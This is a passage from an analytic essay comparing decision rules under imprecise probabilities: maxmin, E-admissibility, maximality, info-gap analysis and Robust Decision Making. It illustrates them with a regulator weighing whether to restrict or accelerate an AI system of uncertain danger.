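Maxmin selects an E-admissible option here because 60% is the worst prior for both Proceed and Accelerate, and Restrict does equally well under any prior. When options do badly in different states, maxmin can select an option that is not E-admissible. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the rules on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads.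 Maxmin selects the sure 2.35. That option is not the best under any prior, because a lottery that gives the second option an 80% chance and the third a 20% chance has an expected payoff of 2.4 on both heads and tails. By contrast, a chooser who judges each option only by its expected payoff under its most favorable prior always selects an E-admissible option, because no rival can do better under the prior most favorable to her choice.

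### Levi's objection to maximality

Levi argues that maximality ignores information about how much is at stake. In his example, one bet wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second bet does the reverse, and the chooser may decline both. She treats every probability from 0 to 100% as admissible. Whatever the probability, one of the two bets has an expected gain of at least $5, so E-admissibility forbids declining. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, declining is the best option when the probability is between 45% and 55%, so E-admissibility permits it. Maximality permits declining in both versions because it compares options only in pairs, and neither bet beats declining at every probability in either version.

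He argues that a person shouldn't judge an option permissible if no prior she allows makes it the best, just as she shouldn't judge a proposition true after ruling it out.

Walley answers that the two rules permit exactly the same choices if the credal set includes its endpoints and the menu includes every lottery between the options. The regulator's menu would then include the mixture of Restrict and Accelerate that dominates Proceed, so Proceed would no longer be maximal. Levi replies that such menus are the exception, because if every lottery were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

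Levi seems right about menus in general. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, adopts a similar convention for health care decisions, counting a lottery as an option only if the analyst lists it. But if there are no lotteries, a defender of maximality can truthfully say that nothing on the menu beats Proceed under every prior. The regulator still needs a different prior to defend Proceed against each rival. If an inquiry asked why she did not restrict, she would have to cite a probability of danger below 10%, and if it asked why she did not accelerate, one above 48.7%.

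### What an observer can infer

If an observer knows the costs, the regulator's rule, and that her credal set is a range without gaps, he can learn something about the limits of that range from each choice she makes.

| Choice | Under maxmin | Under E-admissibility | Under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | highest probability is at least 35.6% | highest is at least 35.6% | highest is at least 35.6% |
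| Accelerate | highest is at most 35.6% | lowest is at most 35.6% | lowest is at most 35.6% |
| Proceed | never chosen | never chosen | lowest is at most 10% and highest is at least 48.7% |

Under E-admissibility, her credal set must overlap the interval implied by her choice but need not lie inside it, so most of the probabilities she admits could favour another option. If she restricted one system and accelerated another with the same costs and evidence, her choices would be consistent with the rule, and the observer could conclude only that her credal set includes 35.6%.

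Under maximality, her choice of Proceed has an empty implied interval, so we can't tell from it which odds she favours. It does show that she is very unsure, because her range must cover everything from 10% to 48.7%.

We can infer even less from a choice made under maximality if her set of probabilities may have gaps. Suppose we replace Proceed with a pilot scheme that gains 60 if the system is safe and loses 60 if it is dangerous. The pilot is the best option if the probability of danger is between 20% and 58.3%. If she follows E-admissibility and picks the pilot, she must admit some probability in that interval. But suppose she admits only 5% and 60%, the estimates of two advisers. Maximality still permits the pilot, because it beats Restrict at 5% and Accelerate at 60%, although neither adviser thinks it is the best option. Levi would not allow such a set, because he requires credal sets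 to be convex. Schervish and colleagues show that E-admissibility can distinguish even some convex sets that maximality and maxmin treat alike, because it is the only one of the three rules that does not reduce to comparing options in pairs.

E-admissibility ensures that each choice fits some prior in the set, but a series of choices need not fit any one of them. If Restrict is the only alternative, the regulator may proceed, and doing so implies a probability of at most 10%. If Accelerate is the only alternative, she may also proceed, but doing so implies a probability of at least 48.7%. If all three options are available, she is not permitted to proceed. Under E-admissibility, as under minimax regret, whether an option is permitted therefore depends on which others are available. Levi accepts this. In his view, choosing a permitted option commits her to regarding it as best under one of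 the priors she admits, but not to treating that prior as the only correct one.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, goes further and argues that a rational response to ambiguity should depend on the menu, because people should aim for robust choices and robustness depends on the alternatives. If we force such people to choose consistently across menus, they will appear averse to ambiguity, which he regards as only "semi-rational". An economist who recovers a credal set by assuming maxmin might then mistake a byproduct of that consistency for the person's attitude.

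### Is permission enough?

With a probability range of 5% to 60%, maximality rules out none of a minister's options. If she asks what to do and is told that she can either restrict or accelerate, she may feel that she has received no advice. Maxmin always gives an answer, even if she knows nothing about the odds.

Troffaes points out that the permissive rules have an advantage, because the list of permitted options can only shrink as the credal set shrinks. Evidence that raised the bottom of the regulator's range above 10% would rule out Proceed under maximality. Evidence that brought the top below 35.6% would leave only Accelerate under both rules, and evidence that raised the bottom above 35.6% would leave only Restrict. The regulator can therefore see that the most important question is whether the probability of danger is above or below 35.6%. She could not see this from maxmin's result,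 which is Restrict whether her range is 5% to 60% or 59% to 60%.

Levi also says that refusing to give a single probability can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one, rather than from confusion (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). On this view, two experts who have read the same reports could reasonably recommend different options. This is different from saying that the options are equally good. If Restrict cost 9 instead of 10, a regulator who had been indifferent between it and Accelerate would now prefer it, but E-admissibility would still permit both.

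*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) objects that all three rules average over outcomes and may therefore accept a known but severe risk. If the regulator learned that danger had a probability of exactly 5%, she would accelerate under each rule, even though she could lose 200. If 200 already measures how bad that loss is, anyone who rejects this choice is objecting to averaging, and more precise odds would not resolve that objection.

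### Breaking the tie

E-admissibility does not determine which permitted option the regulator should choose. If she chooses arbitrarily each time, she may make trades that together are certain to lose money. Take again the ticket that pays 100 if the system is dangerous, with a probability range of 5% to 60%. Every rule here requires her to buy it at a price below 5 and to sell it at a price above 60. Schervish and colleagues prove that a person who accepts only bets that a rule requires can never end up with a combination that is certain to lose. But at prices between 5 and 60, E-admissibility permits her to buy or to sell. She could sell a ticket for 10 and later buy one for 50, losing 40 whether or not the system is dangerous. Each trade is best under some prior in her set, though no prior favours both. A government could similarly waste money by paying to restrict a technology and then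 paying again to undo the restriction, with no new evidence.

She could avoid this by settling on one prior in her set, say 30%, and using it whenever her rule permits several options. The option that is best at 30% is always E-admissible, so she would choose it every time. An observer could not tell her from someone who believed the probability of danger was 30%, and the rest of her credal set would have no effect on her choices.

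Levi prefers a different second step, based on what he calls security, which lets the chooser pick the E-admissible option whose worst result is best. This step also helps him explain Ellsberg's urns. As *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) notes, a set of priors can make it permissible to bet on the urn with known contents, but it doesn't explain why anyone would definitely prefer to. The paper calls a two-step rule very plausible but questions whether the second step is as harmless as Levi says.

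Breaking ties by security is not harmless for a safety regulator. Suppose every option costs at least as much in the dangerous state as in the safe one, as with Proceed, Restrict and Accelerate. An option's cost in the dangerous state matters more as danger becomes more likely, so the E-admissible option with the lowest worst cost is the one that is best at the highest probability of danger she admits. On these menus, she therefore acts as if danger had a probability of 60%. Given only Proceed and Restrict, for instance, she would restrict at any cost up to 60. A maxmin chooser with the same credal set would do the same.

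Maxmin and Levi's rule differ on menus like Levi's first pair of bets, where maxmin requires the decision maker to decline and E-admissibility rules out declining. They also differ in principle, because Levi treats security as a value that the decision maker adds after considering the odds. An observer who sees only her decisions about dangerous technologies cannot detect that difference.

Other ways of breaking ties do not restore a fixed probability. If a law required her to choose whichever permitted option was easiest to reverse, her choices would depend on the details of each policy, and an observer could infer only that her credal set overlapped each implied interval. Counting the priors that favour each option is less neutral, because it requires a way to measure sets of priors, which is also a problem for Robust Decision Making.

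### When free information is unwelcome

Seidenfeld (2004), in *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules*, compared maxmin with E-admissibility and argued against using maxmin for decisions made in stages. Schervish and colleagues attribute maxmin's problem with these decisions to its violation of the independence axiom. E-admissibility keeps a form of independence, since a lottery between two forbidden options is also forbidden, but it does not rank the options.

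An example shows what can go wrong. Suppose somebody has tossed a fair coin out of the regulator's sight and offers her, for 45, a ticket that pays 100 if it landed heads. The coin has nothing to do with the AI system. Her expected gain from buying the ticket is 5 under every prior she admits, so all three rules require her to buy it.

Before she decides, an engineer who knows how the coin landed and whether the system is dangerous offers to tell her, for free, whether the two "match" (heads with danger, or tails with safety). If they match, heads is as likely as danger, so its probability lies between 5% and 60%. If they do not match, heads is as likely as safety, so its probability lies between 40% and 95%. Under the worst prior, the ticket is worth 5 after the first message and 40 after the second. Both are below 45, so a maxmin chooser would decline the ticket whatever the engineer told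 her. If she foresees this, she will refuse to listen and would pay up to 5 to keep him quiet.

Under E-admissibility, she may listen and then buy the ticket after either message, which keeps the expected gain of 5 under every prior. But the rule also permits her to decline after either message, so she has to trust herself to carry out the plan. If she breaks ties by security, which is Levi's second step, she won't carry it out. She could lose 45 by buying the ticket and nothing by declining it, so she would decline after either message. She then has the same reason as the maxmin chooser to refuse the engineer's offer.

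This aversion does not extend to complete information. Iskandar proves that learning the true state for free never has negative value under maxmin, because the chooser can then take the best option in each state, whatever the prior. If the regulator learned for certain whether the system was safe, she would accelerate it if it was safe and restrict it if it was dangerous, for an expected gain of 32 under her worst prior. Without the information, she restricts at a cost of 10, so a perfect test is worth 42 to her.

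Iskandar notes that E-admissibility and maximality give the test a single value only if she adds a rule for choosing among the permitted options. If she would restrict without the test, it is worth between 42 and about 100, depending on the prior. If she would accelerate without it, it is worth between 9.5 and 114. A ministry that planned to restrict could therefore justify funding the test at a price of 30 under every prior, but one that planned to accelerate could justify it only under priors that put the probability of danger above about 16%.

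## Does info-gap analysis do without likelihoods?

Anyone who uses a credal set has to decide which priors to admit, and a regulator who cannot name one probability of danger may find it just as hard to name the lowest and the highest. Info-gap analysis does not require her to fix the width of the range. She starts from her best estimate and works out how wrong it can be before each option becomes unacceptable.

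Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, sets out the method. The chooser begins with an estimate of whatever she is unsure about. Around it she draws a family of nested sets. The set of size zero contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. She then fixes a requirement *G*, which is the highest loss she can accept. An option's robustness is

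the largest *h* such that the option's loss is at most *G* for every value in *U*(*h*),

where *U*(*h*) is the set of size *h*. If the option misses the requirement even at the estimate, its robustness is zero. She picks the option with the greatest robustness. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for seeking an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one.

### The requirement decides

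Suppose the regulator estimates the chance of danger at 2%, and the set of size *h* contains every probability within *h* percentage points of that. She requires that expected cost not exceed a ceiling.

| Ceiling on expected cost | Error that Proceed tolerates | Error that Restrict tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 points | any | Restrict |
| 8 | 6 points | none | Proceed |

Proceed has an expected cost of 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of danger, so it meets a ceiling of 12 as long as *p* is at most 12%. Restrict costs 10 whatever *p* is, so it meets a ceiling of 12 but not a ceiling of 8.

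Her evidence is the same in both rows. But by demanding a lower expected cost, she has switched from the cautious option to the risky one, and the implied interval for the probability of danger has moved from 10%–100% to 0–10%. She switches at a ceiling of 10, which is the cost of restricting. She would make the same two choices if her estimate were 1% or 7%.

Ben-Haim defends this dependence on the requirement with the example of a foraging animal that will die overnight unless it eats enough. It can stay at a site with a known yield or move to one that is probably richer but uncertain. If it needs little, staying longer at the known site is more robust. If the known site cannot supply enough, it has to risk moving. This argument is convincing for starvation, where slightly too little food is as bad as none. It is less convincing for a regulator, because an expected cost of 10 is only a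 little worse than one of 8, yet a ceiling of 8 rules out Restrict just as it would rule out an option costing 1,000.

Although the regulator used no prior, we can often find one that fits her choice. Suppose no option becomes cheaper as danger becomes more likely. The most robust option then stays within her ceiling up to a higher probability than its rivals do. At that probability its expected cost equals the ceiling and every rival costs at least as much, so it is the best option for anyone who believes that figure. With a ceiling of 8, the figure is 8%. (If the option never reaches the ceiling, as with Restrict and a ceiling of 12, certainty of danger will serve.)

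Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, analyse a case with many options, in which an inspector decides how many of 250 imported animals to test for a disease. She knows only that each animal's probability of infection is small, so her sets run from zero upwards. An undetected outbreak costs 10 million.

| Ceiling on expected cost | Animals she tests | Highest infection probability she can tolerate |
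|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

Each figure in the last column is also a probability at which that number of tests has the lowest expected cost. An inspector who raises her ceiling from 0.5 million to 4 million therefore acts as if infection were ten times as common, although she has learned nothing about the disease. Troffaes and Gosling also calculated that someone with an ordinary prior with a mean of 0.16% would choose 10 tests.

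They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an info-gap choice is maximal for a suitable set of priors, which means that no single rival beats it under all of them. But the choice may not be best under any one prior. In the coin example from the discussion of E-admissibility, one option pays 2.35 for certain, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. Suppose someone estimates the chance of heads at 40% and requires an expected payoff of at least 2.3. Her estimate can be off by 10 percentage points before the second option falls short, by 2.5 points before the third does, and by any amount if she takes the sure payment. Info-gap analysis therefore selects the sure payment, though no prior makes it the best of the three.

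### The estimate and the distance

The estimate matters more when options do badly in different states. Suppose the regulator can either proceed or order the rebuild, which costs 30 if the system was safe and 10 if it was dangerous. If her ceiling is 29, proceeding meets it when the probability of danger is at most 29%, and rebuilding meets it when that probability is at least 5%.

| Estimate | Measure of error | Proceed tolerates | Rebuild tolerates | Choice |
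|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | percentage points | 19 points | 5 points | Proceed |
| 20% | percentage points | 9 points | 15 points | Rebuild |
| 10% | share of the way to 0 or 100% | 21% | 50% | Rebuild |

The measure in the last row comes from one of Ben-Haim's own examples. The set grows in both directions, at speeds that make it reach 0 and 100% at the same time. A fall from 10% to 5% covers half the distance to zero, while a rise from 10% to 29% covers only 21% of the distance to 100%. Rebuild has the lower expected cost only if the probability of danger is above 25%. So with the same estimate of 10%, she acts as if the probability were below or above 25%, depending on how she measures error.

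The regulator's estimate is a judgment of likelihood even if she holds it loosely. Ben-Haim compares the estimate in his own example to a hunch, "like '2 to 1 for model A'". The measure of distance adds a judgment about which errors are comparable, and the rule then gives priority to small errors over large ones. In the first row, Rebuild meets the ceiling at 95% of the possible probabilities and Proceed at only 29% of them. The regulator still proceeds, because the nearest probability at which Proceed fails is further from her estimate than the nearest at which Rebuild fails. For a regulator who wants the best chance of meeting her ceiling, this is a good reason only if she thinks the true figure is more likely to be below 5% than above 29%.

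Ben-Haim (2010) denies that the sets imply any such judgment. He writes that an info-gap model is compatible with infinitely many distributions and does not distinguish between them, so it contains less information than any distribution, including a uniform one. He was answering a common suspicion. Gelman (2009), for example, posted a message on his blog from a reader who felt that info-gap was really a Bayes rule with a non-informative prior.

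Ben-Haim is right about the uniform distribution, which favours Restrict whatever the ceiling, while the info-gap regulator proceeds with a ceiling of 8. But his reply covers only the nested sets, which can be listed without assuming anything about likelihood. The regulator also has to rank her options, and she needs a reason to prefer the one that fails only at larger errors. The obvious reason is that larger errors are less likely.

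The same difficulty grows when the regulator is unsure of several quantities. In *Robust decision making under severe uncertainty for conservation management*, Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reanalysed an earlier conservation decision by allowing for errors in both the probabilities and the utilities. The regulator could do the same, allowing equal percentage errors in her 2% estimate and in the loss of 100. Proceed would then meet a ceiling of 8 on expected loss even if both figures doubled, since 4% of 200 is 8. But she would be treating a doubled probability and a doubled loss as errors of equal size, which is hard to justify unless she has some idea how often such estimates go wrong.

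Some engineers now build likelihood into the distance explicitly. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) plan electricity supply when solar output and demand are uncertain. They index the sets by a confidence level. For each period, the set is a narrow interval to which every distribution compatible with the data assigns at least that probability. The operator looks for the plan that stays within budget at the highest confidence level. Xiong and colleagues use this method partly because symmetric sets can miss the most important case, when generation is low and demand is high. An operator can easily interpret this kind of robustness, but only because the network has produced the data to estimate it.

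### Robustness and the chance of success

Ben-Haim's main argument for trusting robustness is a group of "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which the more robust option is also the more likely to meet the requirement. The chooser can then improve her chance of success without knowing what it is. The simplest theorem requires that:

- the loss depends on a single uncertain number and never falls as that number rises (or never rises)
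- both options have positive and finite robustness
- the sets grow without jumps
- neither the sets nor the true distribution of the number depends on which option she chooses.

The restriction that averts only half the harm produces a loss of 10 if the system is safe and 60 if it is dangerous. If the ceiling is 30, this restriction succeeds when the probability of danger is at most 40%, while Proceed succeeds only when it is at most 30%. The restriction is more robust, and because it succeeds whenever Proceed does, it is at least as likely to succeed under any distribution. The theorem is correct here, but the regulator could have reached the same conclusion by comparing 30% with 40%, without an estimate or any sets.

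The losses must also move in the same direction for both options. As danger becomes more likely, the loss from Proceed rises while the loss from Rebuild falls. With an estimate of 10% and errors measured in percentage points, Proceed is more robust. But if the true probability were equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, Proceed would have a 29% chance of keeping its loss within the ceiling, and Rebuild would have a 95% chance.

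"Success" in these examples also has the unusual meaning that the true probability of danger is low enough (or, for Rebuild, high enough). It is unclear what that probability would be for a single system that is already either safe or dangerous. This definition works better if the regulator oversees many systems and is unsure what share of them are dangerous.

She can check most of the conditions without probabilities, because she builds the sets herself and knows how the costs behave. The exception is the condition that the true distribution must not depend on her choice. She needs no numbers to check it, but she must know that proceeding would not itself make danger more likely, for instance by encouraging developers to hurry.

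A more general theorem drops this condition and requires "coherence" between the sets and the distribution. Coherence compares how far each option's point of failure lies beyond the edge of its set, compares the options' probabilities of success, and requires the two comparisons to agree. To verify coherence, she would therefore have to know which option is more likely to succeed, which is what she wanted to learn from the theorem. Ben-Haim raises this problem himself and answers that animals and firms whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, so coherent sets spread even if nobody checks them. This could explain habits that have faced many rounds of selection, but a government's first decision about a new technology has not been through any.

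A third theorem covers choices that change the distribution in a known way, for example by shifting its mean or stretching its spread. The chooser must know how the mean and spread depend on her choice, but not whether the distribution is normal or uniform. This is much less than knowing the full distribution, but it is still knowledge about likelihoods. Ben-Haim, who later published the theorems in *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014), acknowledges that the conditions may not hold in practice.

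### Sniedovich's criticism

Ben-Haim's books present info-gap as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proves that it is a case of Wald's maximin. The proof treats the decision as a game in which the chooser picks an option and a set size together, and nature then picks the worst value in that set. The chooser scores the size of the set if the option still meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. With a ceiling of 8%, the regulator can score 6 by picking Proceed and a size of 6 points. If she picked 7 points, nature would pick a probability of 9% and she would score zero. Her best guaranteed score equals the greatest robustness of any available option.

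Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a minimax chooser by assigning her a suitable range of uncertainty. But he denies that the two rules would always agree if she had a range of her own. Suppose she thinks the probability of danger could be as high as 30%, and chooses between Proceed and the restriction that averts half the harm. Minimax selects the restriction, whose worst expected cost is 25, compared with 30 for Proceed. If she needs an expected cost of at most 15, Proceed meets that requirement for probabilities up to 15% and the restriction only up to 10%, so info-gap selects Proceed. Ben-Haim adds that people are often surer of what they need than of how wrong they could be.

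These positions are compatible because the payoff in Sniedovich's game is the size of the set, whereas Ben-Haim's minimax chooser minimizes the worst-case loss. The proof refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it does not show that the method gives bad advice.

Sniedovich's other objection, that the analysis is local, is more damaging. He proves that an info-gap result does not change with the range of possibilities, as long as that range extends a little beyond the winning option's set. With a ceiling of 8%, the regulator proceeds with a robustness of 6 points whether the probability of danger could be as high as 100% or she knows it cannot exceed 9%. The result does depend on the estimate. In his example, an investor who needs a return of 10 divides her money between two assets. If she estimates their values at 16 and 14, she puts 60% in the first, and if she estimates both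 at 20, she splits the money equally. Sniedovich argues that if the uncertainty is severe, she has no reason to prefer either estimate, and if she has a good estimate, the uncertainty is not severe.

Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local because the sets usually grow without limit, and that nobody has to assume the estimate is correct, since the purpose is to find out how wrong it can be. The sets do grow, but Sniedovich's proof shows that those well beyond the winner's robustness don't affect the ranking. Still, a local analysis can cover a wide range of errors. With a ceiling of 12, Restrict is safe against every possible error. Sniedovich's dilemma also leaves out a common case, in which people trust an estimate to be roughly right but don't know how far off it could be. But this kind of trust is a belief about likelihood, which is a problem for Ben-Haim.

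The dispute continued among ecologists, who had begun to use the method. Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended it in a letter, *Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications*. Sniedovich replied in *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) that the "radius of stability", a measure of how far a quantity can move from its nominal value before a system fails, had filled any such gap decades earlier. Hayes and colleagues reviewed the ecological applications and raised concerns about the method's local analysis, its sensitivity to the initial estimate, arbitrary choices in modelling errors and the "ad hoc introduction of notions of plausibility" (quoted in Sniedovich's *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013).

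Plausibility is hard to keep out of the analysis, because the regulator has to decide whether a robustness of 6 points is enough. Ben-Haim calls this a value judgment, and it partly is, because it depends on how bad missing the requirement would be. But it also depends on how often estimates like hers are wrong by more than 6 points. In the forecasting tournament on extinction from AI, the expert at the 75th percentile was 9 points above the median expert. If the regulator's advisers disagreed as widely about danger, she would have good reason to think 6 points too few, and that reason would be evidence about likelihood.

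## Does Robust Decision Making do without likelihoods?

Unlike info-gap analysis, Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, does not need a best estimate. Analysts test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures across the whole range they consider plausible, so they also examine dangers far from anyone's best guess.

Lempert (2014), in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, contrasts this with ordinary benefit-cost analysis. There, experts first agree on the probabilities and then rank the options. In Robust Decision Making, the parties put off any agreement about probabilities until they have seen how the options perform under many different assumptions. The work has five steps:

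1. The parties settle their goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that links them.
2. Analysts run the model under many combinations of assumptions. Each combination is called a future.
3. They look for the conditions under which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. They compare the tradeoffs between policies under those conditions.
5. The parties revise the policies or add new ones, and repeat the process until they settle on one.

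Analysts usually judge a policy's performance in each future by its regret. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret must be for a policy to count as good enough, and assume that the decision makers set the limit themselves. They call the resulting rule robust satisficing. It selects the option that is good enough in the widest range of futures.

### Finding where a plan fails

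Scenario discovery is easy if only one quantity is uncertain. With a ceiling of 12 on expected cost, Proceed fails whenever the probability of danger *p* is above 12%. With many uncertain quantities, failures may be scattered, with no simple boundary separating them from successes. An algorithm then looks for "boxes", each defined by limits on a few of the quantities, and scores them on coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the boxes, and density is the share of the futures inside a box that are failures. A box around every future has perfect coverage but low density, and shrinking it to raise density usually leaves some failures outside. Analysts therefore choose a compromise, and they also prefer boxes that are easy to understand.

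Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a study of water supply in southern California. The analysts sampled 500 futures over 16 uncertain quantities, and counted a base plan as failing in a future if any rival plan beat it by more than a chosen amount. They then selected two "boxes", sets of futures defined by limits on only three of the 16 quantities. In the first box the plan builds too much supply, and in the second, which they named "Rapid Growth", it builds too little. The plan fails in 63% of the sampled futures in the first box and 61% of those in the second, and a quarter of its failures lie outside both boxes.

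### The sampling plan as a distribution

Coverage and density are shares of the sampled futures, so they depend on where the analysts sample. Suppose the regulator considers probabilities of danger from 0.1% to 100%. If she samples them evenly, half of her futures have a probability above 50%. If she samples them evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts as many futures between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%, half of her futures have a probability below 3.2%. Both plans are reasonable. The forecasts of extinction from AI differed by factors of ten or more, and an analyst who wanted to represent that disagreement might well choose the logarithmic scale.

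With a ceiling of 12, Proceed is satisfactory in about 12% of the futures under the first plan and about 69% under the second. The scores used in scenario discovery also change. These are the scores of two rough descriptions of where Proceed fails:

| Box | Even sample: coverage | Even sample: density | Logarithmic sample: coverage | Logarithmic sample: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger above 5% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 71% |
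| Danger above 30% | 80% | 100% | 57% | 100% |

Running more futures would not help, because a million futures drawn under either plan would give the same shares.

The sampling plan can also determine the choice. Suppose the regulator again chooses between Proceed and Rebuild with a ceiling of 29. Proceed meets the ceiling if the probability is at most 29%, and Rebuild meets it if the probability is at least 5%.

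| | Even sample | Logarithmic sample |
|---|---|---|
| Futures in which Proceed is satisfactory | 29% | 82% |
| Futures in which Rebuild is satisfactory | 95% | 43% |
| Choice | Rebuild | Proceed |

The two options break even at 25%. When the regulator changes how she samples, the interval implied by her choice moves from 25%–100% to 0%–25%, even though her evidence, costs, range and ceiling stay the same.

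The share of satisfactory futures is the probability that an option turns out satisfactory if every sampled future is equally likely. Choosing the option with the largest share is the same as maximising expected utility under that distribution, with a utility of 1 for any satisfactory result and 0 for any other. This scale ignores how far a result is above or below the ceiling, so the chosen option may not be the best under any prior when results are measured on the original scale of costs. In the coin example, a chooser who requires an expected payoff of 2.3 selects the sure payment, as she would under info-gap analysis, although no prior makes it the best option.

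### Counting priors

Two earlier rules made this kind of counting explicit. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta considered planners whose first decision limits which long-run plans remain open. They measured the decision's robustness by the fraction of acceptable long-run plans it keeps available. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the three acknowledged this was equivalent to using utilities of 1 and 0 under the Laplace rule, which treats every possibility as equally likely.

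Under Martin Starr's domain criterion, from the 1960s, the chooser considers every possible prior, weights them equally, and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. Starr thought this better than the Laplace rule because it does not depend on one particular set of probabilities. Robert Lempert, who helped develop Robust Decision Making, has cited the criterion as an inspiration.

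With two options and two states, Starr's criterion always agrees with a prior of 50% on each state, but with more options it can disagree. An example is the regulator's choice between Accelerate, Restrict and the pilot scheme, which gains 60 if the system is safe and loses 60 if it is dangerous.

| | Probabilities of danger at which it is best | Share of priors | Expected cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
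| Accelerate | below 20% | 20% | 52.5 |
| Pilot | 20% to 58.3% | 38.3% | 0 |
| Restrict | above 58.3% | 41.7% | 10 |

Starr's domain criterion selects Restrict, while the Laplace rule selects the pilot. The domain criterion depends on how many priors favour an option, but not on how large the option's advantage is under each prior.

The choice also depends on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose the regulator can enforce Restrict more strictly, at a cost of 12 if the system is safe and 9 if it is dangerous. The strict version is best when the probability of danger is above 66.7%, which leaves the ordinary version best for only 8.3% of the priors. The pilot then has the largest share and wins, although neither the pilot nor the evidence has changed.

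Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. The domain criterion resembles plurality voting, since each prior counts as one vote for the option that ranks best under it. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, since each prior counts as a vote for every option that is good enough under it. If "good enough" means keeping cost within a fixed limit, new options cannot split the vote. But Robust Decision Making usually defines it as having small regret, which depends on the other options available, so new options can still change the result.

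Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed level, and they give a second reason for it. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, we would call this a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret. This is a good argument against using regret to measure safety, but a fixed level still requires counting. The regulator used a fixed ceiling of 29, and her choice still depended on the sampling plan.

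### Is the measure a probability?

The need to count comes from the main argument for robustness, which is that a policy that is best under somebody's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad think the same complaint applies to the other rules for credal sets, because under those rules one or two priors determine the choice. To object that a different option is better under most of the priors, one needs a measure over the set of priors that defines "most". An obvious candidate is a second-order probability, which is the probability that each prior is the right one.

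This would be awkward for people who adopt the method because they distrust precise probabilities. If the evidence is too poor to support a probability of danger, it is hard to see how it could support a probability distribution over probabilities of danger. Savage also pointed out that anyone who has such a distribution can average it. The even sample from 0.1% to 100% averages 50%, and the logarithmic sample averages 14.5%. The regulator would then have a single probability of danger, and would have gained nothing by starting with many.

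Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A measure is a probability only if exactly one of the possibilities it applies to is true. Some philosophers, including J. M. Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person would have imprecise opinions. On this view, the regulator's whole set of priors represents the right response to her evidence, and no single prior in it is the correct one. A measure of how many priors support a policy is then more like a count of votes than a judgment about which prior is right, and Savage's averaging has no basis.

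They are unsure how persuasive this is. Counting priors may appeal only because we implicitly treat one of them as correct. Specialists in deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct probability exists.

The reply is weaker still when the analyst counts states, as in most applications of Robust Decision Making. Exactly one state is true, so a measure over states looks just like a probability distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad say this makes it harder to rebut the charge that the method uses probabilities implicitly. Whether the regulator can give the reply depends on what *p* stands for. If she is judging one system, *p* can be her own degree of belief, and she can deny that any value is the true one. But if she oversees thousands of systems and *p* is the share that are dangerous, exactly one value is true, so she cannot give that reply.

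Even where the reply succeeds, it answers only the charge of incoherence. The regulator still has to choose a measure, and that choice still determines whether she rebuilds or proceeds. If she says her weights are votes and not probabilities, she needs some other reason for giving the priors between 10% and 100% either nine-tenths or one-third of the votes. It is hard to think of a reason that does not depend on which priors are more credible.

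### Putting the odds back in

Practitioners often bring in probabilities openly at a later step. In an early application, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should combine carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology. They measured the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two in 1,611 futures. They then drew a map whose axes were the probability that climate change does great damage and the probability that the economy departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy is better than the tax alone where both probabilities are moderate or large.

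This map shows implied intervals in two dimensions instead of one. A government that chooses the tax alone can see which pairs of probabilities would justify that choice. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, shows a similar map for the Colorado River, from a study that tested water policies in 24,000 futures. That map marks the probabilities under which current management is best and those under which more radical changes may be needed.

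The 2014 paper gives a more detailed case, in which the Port of Los Angeles was considering whether to protect a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next upgrade. Protection would add 1% to the upgrade's cost, but without it, frequent flooding might force the port to replace the terminal early. Lempert and his colleagues used an ordinary probability distribution for the well-understood causes of sea-level rise. They treated five other quantities as deeply uncertain, including the speed of any abrupt rise and the lifetime of the terminal, and sampled 500 futures across their ranges. Protection was worth its cost in about a third of these futures.

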